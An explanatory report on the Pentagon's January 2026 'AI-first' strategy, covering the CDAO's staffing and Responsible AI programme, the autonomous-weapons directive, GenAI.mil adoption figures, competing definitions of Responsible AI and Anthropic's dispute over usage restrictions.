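# The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and its capacity to oversee military AI

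## How the Pentagon oversees its own AI

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force and told its leaders that "speed wins" in military AI. Nine months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that the office in charge of the responsible use of military AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

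Hegseth gave the order in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum dated 9 January (the "January strategy"). The staffing count in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) dates from February 2026, so it describes the office one month after the order rather than nine months after it.

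The "Department of War" and the "Department of Defense" are the same body. An executive order of 5 September 2025 added "Department of War" as a secondary name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), and GAO's auditors still use "Department of Defense". "The Pentagon", the name of the headquarters building, also refers to the department. Its civilian and military staff of about three million work in what it calls components: the military services, the combatant commands that run operations, and defense agencies.

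These components use AI for many things, from office work to finding targets. GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, cites Maven, which began in 2017, as an example. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and alerts analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Officials reported 378 separate AI uses across the department as of February 2026.

The official responsible for all this is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, or CDAO, an abbreviation that also stands for the officer's staff. The post grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to coordinate its larger AI projects. In December 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks, ordered the creation of the CDAO as the center's successor, reporting directly to her. (Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to an under secretary instead.)

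The CDAO both promotes AI and oversees it. Under a February 2022 memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the new office was to write the department's AI policy, remove barriers to adoption, and build the infrastructure that components need for their own systems. Its Responsible AI Division, whose programme GAO audited, also had both roles. CDAO officials told GAO that the division was responsible for speeding up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and for reducing policy barriers. Two neighbouring branches share the work. One adjusts AI policy and looks for gaps in it, and the other plans to collect lessons from the components and circulate them.

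### From five principles to 64 tasks

Responsible AI, with capitals, is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI lawful, ethical and trustworthy. It began with a set of principles from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body. The board spent 15 months on them and consulted AI experts, current and former defense leaders and the public, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* presented them as a guide for a department that also had to keep its competitive advantage in AI. The Secretary of Defense adopted all five on 21 February 2020, for combat and non-combat uses alike:

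- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the people who work with a system understand the technology and how it operates, and auditors can inspect its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system is in service.
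- Governable: systems do what their designers intended, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and have an off switch for when they misbehave.

These principles are fairly loose aims. None specifies how much testing is enough or how much an operator needs to understand. Someone has to turn them into requirements that an engineer can meet and a tester can check, and the Pentagon gave much of that job to the CDAO.

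A first step came on 26 May 2021. In *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles and set out six "foundational tenets", which are areas of work:

- Governance: structures and processes for oversight and accountability, both in each component and across the department, with clear guidelines and incentives.
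- Warfighter trust: training for users, together with a testing framework that draws on live monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from the people who use it.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools, policies and risk management that carry Responsible AI through every stage of building or buying a system.
- Requirements validation: Responsible AI as part of the formal statement of what a new system must do.
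- Ecosystem: cooperation with other agencies, universities, industry and allies, and the promotion of international norms.
- Workforce: recruiting, training, equipping and keeping people who can do the work.

The three-in-ten figure is most directly relevant to the last of these, a skilled workforce. The Pentagon had identified this as a condition of the programme almost five years before the February 2026 count, and the memorandum set 1 October 2021 as the date for presenting a talent plan.

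The same memorandum created the Responsible AI Working Council, where the components coordinate. Its members are officers at about the rank of colonel, or civilians of equal standing, from the military departments, the Joint Staff, the general counsel's office, the inspector general's office and about a dozen other bodies. The council's main assignment was to draft a plan with concrete actions, timelines and, where possible, metrics. The final version was due within 150 days, or by late October 2021.

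The Pentagon published its plan in 2022 as the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, usually called the Pathway. The plan groups 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", under the six tenets and assigns them to particular offices and components. Many of the tasks concern the tools, processes and resources for applying the ethical principles at each stage of a system's life. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that GAO found CDAO documents showing 29 of the 64 tasks as incomplete as of April 2026.

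The Pathway justifies all this work partly on the grounds that it speeds adoption. An analyst who doubts a system's output will check it by hand or ignore it, and a commander who has seen no evidence that a system works has good reason not to use it. Testing and documentation supply that evidence, so users come to trust the system and adopt it faster. GAO also argues that responsible development matters because it lets troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence. The Pentagon's founding documents on Responsible AI therefore treat oversight as a way to speed adoption rather than a constraint to balance against it. Whether oversight has that effect in practice depends on whether anyone carries out the tasks.

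### Who writes the guidance and who carries it out

The Pentagon runs Responsible AI on what its officials call a federated model. The CDAO issues policy and guidance centrally, while the components carry out the tasks the Pathway assigns them and find their own money, staff and expertise. One of the first tasks completed was for each component to name or hire a Responsible AI lead. A later strategy, from 2023, told components to proceed according to their missions, the relevant laws and their own assessment of how mature they were.

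The Pentagon has an obvious reason to leave this work to its components. The Navy knows more about ships than a central office does, and a few people in the CDAO could not inspect 378 uses of AI one by one. But the arrangement needs a central office that produces guidance and keeps the components talking to one another, and everybody needs to know who is responsible for what. The guidance on responsibilities is still missing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier audit, made seven recommendations, which GAO has no power to enforce. The Pentagon agreed with all of them and has since carried out six. The remaining one is to issue guidance that defines the roles of the services and other organisations in AI work. The CDAO issued a charter for itself in November 2024, but the directive on components' roles was still unfinished in August 2026, when officials estimated that they would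 complete it in April 2027.

Several others can check an AI system, or the people who run it:

- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent judge of whether weapons work in realistic conditions.
- Lawyers review autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against domestic and international law before the department buys or modifies them.
- Commanders must keep the use of such weapons within the limits of their design, testing and approval.
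- The inspector general examines the department from the inside, and has looked at how the CDAO itself governs and buys AI, in the DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*.
- Congress writes the laws, orders audits, and can dictate the organisation chart, as it did when it made the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, another technology office, report straight to the Secretary.

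### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a much more specific rulebook for weapons, Directive 3000.09. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012.

The directive defines weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. The directive also recognises operator-supervised weapons, which are autonomous but let a human stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

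The same hardware can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones from the defense company Anduril. They can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but in the field an operator has made the final decision to attack, which makes them semi-autonomous in use. Much therefore depends on how the military intends to use a weapon and whether it sticks to that.

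The central rule is that every such weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level changes with the setting. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though readers often think it does one or the other. CSIS, a Washington think tank, made this point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the 2023 text takes the same approach.

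The directive does require testing and, for some weapons, approval from senior officials. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, break off or prompt the operator for further input. Changes to the system after fielding require new tests. The aim is to minimise failures, by which the Department of Defense means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, rather than eliminating the risk by never firing.

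Senior officials review autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the same officials must approve again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. This time they check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators actually use the training, that the legal review is finished, and that there is a way to monitor the weapon in service.

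Many systems are exempt from the senior reviews. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming materiel such as missiles, and non-lethal systems that act on equipment without physical force. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with the ethical principles and the Responsible AI Pathway. It also requires the CDAO to issue guidance on how to test such AI, and to work with the under secretary for research on "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. A short-staffed CDAO is therefore a problem for weapons as well as for office software, because the senior reviewers would still have their standards but less guidance on how to tell whether a system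 meets them.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon. It therefore excludes the chatbots that the Pentagon plans to give to all three million staff under the January strategy. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive covers software agents that help plan battles. The Pentagon may settle that question soon, since the White House ordered it in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days.

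### Timeline

- June 2018: The Pentagon sets up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Its first AI strategy dates from the same year.
- October 2019: The Defense Innovation Board recommends five ethical principles.
- 21 February 2020: The Secretary of Defense adopts them.
- 26 May 2021: The Deputy Secretary sets out the six tenets and creates the Working Council.
- 8 December 2021: Hicks orders the creation of the CDAO.
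- 2022: The CDAO replaces the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and the Pentagon publishes the Pathway.
- 25 January 2023: The current version of Directive 3000.09 takes effect.
- November 2023: A new data and AI strategy supersedes the one from 2018.
- 14 August 2025: The Pentagon moves the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth issues the January strategy, one of three coordinated memoranda, and follows them with a speech on 12 January, as the law firm Holland & Knight recounts in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).
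- 14 October 2026: GAO publishes its audit of Responsible AI.

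## What speed means in the January 2026 strategy

Hegseth backed "speed wins" with deadlines, monthly reports and a rule for deciding which AI projects keep their money. But he meant several different things by speed, and the Pentagon can be fast at one and slow at another.

The strategy carries out a policy that President Trump had already set. Hegseth begins the Department of War's memorandum with Executive Order 14179, in which Trump made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. He also aligns his orders with the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The CDAO lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building American infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also point to an April 2025 executive order on faster acquisition (buying equipment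 and services).

### Several clocks

Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with AI models "months or years old". He told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the latest models can reach troops within 30 days of public release, the firmest number in the strategy. Meeting this deadline is to be a primary criterion in future contracts for models. Each release starts a new 30-day period, whether or not the Pentagon is ready, and Kane and Chaudhry note that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, change every few months. Security approval and any testing before deployment have to fit into the same 30 days.

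Cycle time is how long it takes to improve a system already in use. In each cycle, operators use the system, developers learn what went wrong, and operators receive an update. Hegseth wants feedback "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt, but he set no figure for cycle time.

The adoption rate is the share of staff who use AI and how quickly that share grows. Hegseth called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables". He gave no target for adoption either, although he wants all three million military and civilian staff to have access to AI models.

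Hegseth also wants the military to turn technical intelligence about an adversary's equipment into a weapon in "hours not years". He doesn't define a weapon, and whether the goal is feasible depends on what counts as one. Engineers might load a new radar signature into a sensor's software in hours, but they won't design and build a missile in that time.

Some of the projects also aim to speed up combat decisions, which is separate from delivering software faster. A commander could make decisions in seconds with software that took the Pentagon ten years to buy. An office can also install a model the week it comes out, even if nobody ends up using it.

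### The seven pace-setting projects

Hegseth chose seven projects to set the standard for the rest of the department. Each has a single accountable leader, who works with a sponsoring organisation and shows progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Within six months, "transition-partner" users, meaning the people who would take the system over from its developers, had to give a first demonstration. Three projects concern fighting, two intelligence, and two office work:

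- Swarm Forge: elite units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with and against AI, test them, and expand the ones that work.
- Agent Network: AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps with some independence, help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles, up to the execution of a strike.
- Ender's Foundry: developers build better simulations and feed the results into new systems and operations.
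- Open Arsenal: engineers turn technical intelligence into weapons.
- Project Grant: the military changes how it deters adversaries, from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth does not explain what the software would do.
- GenAI.mil: staff get access to commercial AI models, at all classification levels.
- Enterprise Agents: the project team writes a playbook for building and deploying agents in office work.

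Hegseth told every military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity to pick at least three more projects to follow soon after the seven pace-setting projects, and told the CDAO to rank this larger group by speed and impact. When a pace-setting project solves a problem, such as one with data access, the CDAO has to make the solution available to everyone else. The money comes from existing AI programmes, the budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, and a reserve the department holds for such purposes.

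### Data, computing, people and exercises

AI projects often stall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Hegseth therefore gave orders on four of the usual bottlenecks.

Each component had to give the CDAO an up-to-date catalog of its data and how to access it, an obligation dating from a May 2021 memorandum. The CDAO can direct the release of any department data to users with the right clearance and a valid purpose, within security rules. The bigger change is that a component that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify itself to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who either fixes the problem or takes it to the Deputy Secretary.

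According to Holland & Knight, one of the two companion memoranda of 9 January splits Advana, the department's main data platform, into three programmes. One becomes the War Data Platform, to give AI agents and other software standardised access to data. A second supports the department's financial audits, and a third sorts out Advana's many applications. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official interviewed for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, said that none of the AI the office is deploying would succeed unless the department got its "data house in order". Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon still had no unified architecture through which frontier models could reach the operational data they need. They also found that the department often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors don't secure the rights, a problem that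 a data catalog doesn't fix.

Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing, from data centers to equipment in the field, but gave no amount or date. The Pentagon has since requested close to $30 billion for supercomputers and related infrastructure in fiscal year 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). In the same article, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the department's chief technology officer, said that secret work needs its own cloud, cut off from other networks, so the department can't simply rent more capacity from commercial providers. Building that cloud is slow, since approving a Pentagon-owned facility takes six to eighteen months, and more than two years for classified or complex systems, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

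Hegseth ordered the use of special hiring and pay authorities to bring technical staff into AI roles faster, and gave each component 60 days to submit a hiring plan. He did not single out people who test or oversee AI, though nothing in the order excludes them. Components also cannot control how long security clearances take. Kane and Chaudhry report that an engineer waits most of a year for one before starting meaningful work.

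Hegseth told the department's cost analysts to review the funding of any exercise or experiment that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. He also told the CDAO to set criteria for robust experimentation, and asked the Joint Staff for quarterly reports on how the services are adding AI to their warfighting concepts. The funding review gives commanders a financial reason to include AI even when they would rather run an exercise without it, perhaps because the available tools aren't good enough yet.

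### The deadlines

Counted from 9 January 2026, the orders produce this calendar:

| Deadline | What was due | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February (30 days) | At least three follow-on projects each | Military departments, combatant commands, defense agencies and field activities |
| 8 February (30 days) | Data catalogs, delivered to the CDAO | Military departments and other components |
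| 8 February (30 days) | Access routes for intelligence data | Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security |
| 8 February (30 days) | An "AI Integration Lead" in each service and command | Service chiefs and combatant commanders |
| 10 March (60 days) | AI hiring and talent plans, for a decision within a further 30 days | Components |
| 9 April (90 days) | Benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | CDAO |
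| 8 July (180 days) | "Any lawful use" wording in contracts for AI services | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| 9 July (six months) | First user demonstrations of the pace-setting projects | Project leaders |

The benchmarks and the contract wording come from the paragraph where Hegseth redefines Responsible AI. He also created the Barrier Removal Board, which is to meet monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, but he gave no date for its first meeting.

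The catalogs, hiring plans and monthly reports go to officials within the Pentagon, and Hegseth did not tell anyone to publish them. Other projects are in classified annexes. The public can therefore judge the strategy mainly by the models on GenAI.mil and by the demonstrations.

The models arrived slowly at first. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025 and promised more models from other companies (Department of War, 2025, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*). OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In mid-June it still hadn't, and was due in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*). ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), 203 days after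 OpenAI's announcement.

Adding a new company to the platform took nearly seven months, which included clearing its product for sensitive unclassified data. This suggests that the 30-day target is realistic only for companies already on the platform. It does not prove that the Pentagon missed the target, because the 30 days start when a particular model is released, and the version of ChatGPT that staff received in August may have been recent. The speed of later updates would be a better test. The approvals that Vincent describes also do not cover classified data, whereas Hegseth wants models at every classification level.

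### Whether the July demonstrations took place

Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations and had made no statements about the status of the projects. They did not assess the seven projects individually, and whether the department met the deadline varies by project. Their claim that it made no statements is too strong.

GenAI.mil had users before the strategy existed, so its leaders had nothing left to demonstrate.

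A live test credited to Swarm Forge took place at Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January, the day before Hegseth signed the strategy. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that a single operator commanded three types of armed drone, linked by a common communication system, and struck targets almost simultaneously. One of the drones blew up an inflatable tank. The official called it the first drone swarm to use live weapons on US soil.

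A larger test, named Crucible, was due from 22 to 26 June, well within the six months. *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (DefenseScoop, 2026) gives the CDAO's requirements. Companies had to fly at least four drones at once and autonomously complete whole missions, such as reconnaissance or finding and striking a target. The office wanted "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm, under "meaningful human command". Drones that passed would be ready for operational units within 90 days. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists the companies chosen from 133 submissions and names US Special Operations Command among the organisers, so probable users of the drones were involved. Both accounts predate the event, so they establish only what was planned.

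In a list of 2026 milestones on its website, the CDAO credits Swarm Forge with getting new drone technology from development to trained operators in the field within 90 days. The list doesn't identify the drones, the unit or the date. The CDAO's earlier call for proposals had the same 90-day goal, so it's hard to tell whether the office has achieved this or is restating the goal.

The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline, in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options within seconds. Commanders in the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners, and the software builds on work by the companies Palantir and Lumbra. Officials said the system does not select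 or strike targets by itself. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

The announcement mostly describes plans for Agent Network, which "will transform" targeting and will undergo rigorous testing. Nobody in it describes a commander using the agents. The CDAO's list of milestones also treats the first targeting agents as future work, due "within the first year". In June the Pentagon had not mentioned a demonstration of the system by the Pacific, Southern or European command, though one may have taken place by 9 July.

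The other four projects are not on that list of milestones. In the May Federal News Network interview, Mapes described Project Grant in the same words Hegseth had used in January. Enterprise Agents is a slightly different case, because staff had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by June, according to Michael. But the project is supposed to deliver a playbook for building agents quickly and securely, and the number of agents is not evidence that the playbook exists.

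Kane and Chaudhry are therefore wrong about GenAI.mil and possibly about Swarm Forge. On the public record, they look right about Agent Network. The other four teams may have shown their work to the Deputy Secretary in private, as their monthly reports require. But the Pentagon would have good reason to publicise any success if it wanted to prove that speed wins, and it has repeatedly publicised GenAI.mil.

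### How many people use GenAI.mil

Michael gave the best-known figures in June 2026. He said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million six months later, nearly a nineteenfold increase. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, compared the 1.5 million users with a workforce of 3.5 million and found that about 43% of staff were using AI. The share would be 50% if calculated from the three million in Hegseth's memorandum.

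Use has grown, but officials have counted it in different ways. Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", which is hard to reconcile with the number of prompts. In May the platform had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per person over more than five months. If 1.5 million people each sent one prompt a day, they would reach 57 million in 38 days.

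The figure more likely means that 1.5 million people had used the platform at least once. Other officials counted that way. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that one official told it of 1.1 million "unique users" to date and that another put the number above 1.2 million in April. At the end of June, the CDAO announced that over 1.6 million staff "have used" GenAI.mil. A running total like this can only rise, even if most people try the chatbot once and never use it again.

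The September figure is more impressive. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cites a top official for the count. Because it covers a single week, it leaves out people who tried the platform in January and gave up. It equals 57% to 67% of the workforce, depending on which total one uses, and is higher than the 1.7 million that Fortune (2026) reported three weeks earlier, when ChatGPT and Grok arrived. The wider choice of models may have drawn people in, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

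The Pentagon has moved very fast on adoption, but training has not kept up. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for courses, about one for every 30 users, and that there was a waiting list. He saw little cause for alarm because the users were mostly office staff rather than troops in combat, and he compared the rules to those for a web browser. The comparison works for prohibited uses but is less helpful for errors, because an AI tool may write the report itself, which a browser does not usually do.

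### A popular tool that is often wrong

Hegseth ordered two sets of metrics. For the pace-setting projects, the CDAO measures deployment velocity and operational cycle time, and these are the focus of the monthly reports. For AI more widely, it measures usage and "mission impact". The department is to decide which systems get more money and which to retire based "principally" on usage and mission impact. Hegseth left the definitions of all four terms to the CDAO.

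None of them is a measure of accuracy. To see why this matters, take two imaginary tools that answer mechanics' questions about aircraft maintenance. Tool A went into service 20 days after its release, and mechanics love it. Tool B spent 90 days in testing and has a fifth as many users. Suppose that each answer saves a mechanic ten minutes, and that each wrong answer costs an hour to discover and put right. The invented numbers look like this:

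| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Days from release to deployment | 20 | 90 |
| Answers per day | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Hours saved per day, before errors | 8,333 | 1,667 |
| Hours lost to errors per day | 10,000 | 200 |
| Net hours saved per day | −1,667 | 1,467 |

Tool A scores higher on deployment velocity and usage. If the CDAO defines mission impact as time saved and doesn't subtract the time lost to errors, tool A also scores five times as high on that measure. But it wastes 1,667 hours a day on balance, and the department would do better to switch it off. The break-even error rate is the time an answer saves divided by the time an error wastes. Here that is ten minutes divided by sixty, so a tool that is wrong more than about 17% of the time wastes more time than it saves. Mistakes can even raise usage. If mechanics ask again after each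 wrong answer, tool A gets another 10,000 queries a day.

Counting only the time lost to errors also understates the harm they can do. Some errors go undiscovered until a part fails, and an error in targeting may lead to a strike on the wrong building.

A good reply to this is that people stop using unreliable tools. Kane and Chaudhry write that military operators bypass systems they don't trust. Rogelberg cites a survey in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the job by hand. If mechanics notice that tool A is wrong a fifth of the time, they will use it less, and the problem will show up in the metrics without anyone measuring accuracy. Competition between commercial products works roughly like this, and Hegseth wants to bring "market dynamics" into the department.

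But the reply assumes that users can spot errors and are free to stop using the tool. A mechanic will probably notice when a part doesn't fit, but a staff officer who gets a fluent summary of 40 documents may never notice that one figure is wrong. Users also aren't entirely free to stop. Five of the six military branches have adopted GenAI.mil across their organisations over older systems, and commanders risk their exercise budgets if they leave AI out, so usage partly reflects obedience.

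The outcome therefore depends mostly on how the CDAO defines mission impact. If the definition included comparing a tool's errors with those of the people who did the job before, the CDAO would catch tool A quickly. So far, officials have tended to talk about time saved. Michael's example was an annual report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours and that AI could draft in five. A colleague of his described a short-staffed team that wrote such a report with GenAI.mil and called it their best in five years. But the team was judging its own report, and as Rogelberg points out, the quality of the work is still an open question.

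The metrics also affect the people who check AI systems. A tester who spends six weeks establishing that tool A is wrong a fifth of the time lowers its deployment velocity. If the department then withdraws the tool, its usage falls to zero. Both changes count against the project on Hegseth's measures, unless the CDAO treats preventing 10,000 errors a day as mission impact.

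## Two meanings of Responsible AI

The metrics in the January strategy leave out accuracy, which has been part of the Pentagon's idea of Responsible AI since 2020. Hegseth used the term to mean something else in one paragraph of the strategy, under a heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

The Pentagon developed the older meaning of Responsible AI between 2020 and 2022. In this meaning, a responsible system has the properties set out in the five ethical principles, and its developers and users follow procedures such as testing and training. These requirements are meant to help people trust the system and adopt it sooner.

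Responsible AI in Hegseth's sense requires a model to meet two conditions, set out in his Department of War memorandum. It must have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". Tuning is further training that shapes how a model answers. The model must also come without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the vendor's list of things that customers agree not to do with the product.

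The two meanings overlap on truthfulness. If a model distorts facts to suit an ideology, a tester could reject it under Hegseth's first condition or under the older principles on bias and reliability. Otherwise, the two meanings mostly address different things. Hegseth's conditions cover vendors' contract terms, which the five principles don't, but leave out unintended errors, operator training, monitoring and off switches.

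The two meanings can also conflict. Suppose a developer retrains a medical model because it makes more errors on women's records. The older principles call for deliberate steps like this against unintended bias, but an official looking for "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" in models might call it ideological tuning. The older principles also require explicit, well-defined uses for each system, whereas a contract for "any lawful use" doesn't define any. The Pentagon can avoid this second conflict by buying a model for any lawful use and then deciding which uses to test and approve, but someone in the department has to do that work.

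### Two imaginary models

A model that identifies vehicles in drone video might mistake one in ten fuel trucks for missile launchers. That would make it unfit for targeting under the older meaning of Responsible AI, but it would still pass under Hegseth's if the mistakes weren't ideological and the vendor put no limits on its use.

Hegseth objected to tuning that interferes with truthful answers, rather than to errors in general, and "responses to user prompts" describes a chatbot better than software that analyzes video. If the CDAO defined objectivity broadly enough, its benchmarks might still catch an error such as labeling a fuel truck a missile launcher, which is arguably not "objectively truthful".

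A vendor might offer a model that reads satellite images almost perfectly but forbid its use for choosing targets. If the Navy wanted the model to assess storm damage at its bases, the older principles would give it no reason to refuse. Under Hegseth's meaning, the model would fail because of the targeting restriction, even though that restriction has nothing to do with storm damage. The Navy would have to persuade the vendor to drop the restriction or buy another model, perhaps a less accurate one.

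A reasonable argument for being this strict is that the military can't predict everything it will need a model for and doesn't want to renegotiate a contract during a war. But this strictness may leave it with a worse tool for the job it has today.

A department could consistently apply both meanings, and it would then reject both models. The danger is that buyers will apply only Hegseth's conditions, because he ordered officials to write those into procurement criteria and contracts.

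### What became of the three orders

Hegseth gave the CDAO until 9 April to set benchmarks for model objectivity as a "primary procurement criterion". It is unclear whether the office did so.

The Pentagon has acted on a closely related White House policy. On 20 October John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders templates for buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that he presented them as support for Trump's 2025 executive order against "woke AI" and for the budget office's instructions for applying it. Under the order, models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and stay politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

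Tenaglia's templates help officials choose what a vendor must disclose, request the documents and put the requirements into the contract. They are quite different from a benchmark, which normally puts the same questions to different models and scores the answers. A vendor could describe its training honestly and still sell a model that gives inaccurate answers.

The underlying White House policy is also fairly narrow. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires contract terms on neutrality and truthfulness in new purchases of language models. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the policy makes vendors supply information about how they built and modified a model, but it doesn't prohibit any particular model. It also exempts the Pentagon's "national security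 systems", which include systems for intelligence and for commanding forces. Hegseth made no such exception in January, so the CDAO would need its own benchmarks to carry out his order in full.

The second order gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment until 8 July to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had been demanding such terms from at least one company since the autumn of 2025, before Hegseth wrote the strategy. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon's later deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. The demand has therefore affected some important contracts, but it is unclear whether all of them had the standard wording by July.

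The third order, to bring all AI policy already in place into line with the memorandum, had no deadline, and the work appears unfinished. CDAO officials told GAO that their Policy Branch plans to write new policy or revise existing policy. The branch is using "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare particular uses of AI with current policy and look for gaps, risks and safety problems.

The 2020 principles remain in force. Hegseth didn't repeal or mention them. GAO's October 2026 audit still defines Responsible AI as the approach that implements them and treats his paragraph as a clarification, and the weapons directive still requires compliance with them. But principles this loose depend on detailed guidance, which the third order tells the CDAO to revise. The Pentagon could therefore keep all five principles and still change what they require in practice.

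### What Anthropic refused to allow

The main test of Hegseth's meaning of Responsible AI has been a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025, the CDAO gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

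The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

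Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave technical reasons as well as political and moral ones. He said Anthropic's training and testing of Claude had shown that it wasn't safe for either purpose. It wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing law, and Amodei argued that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values.

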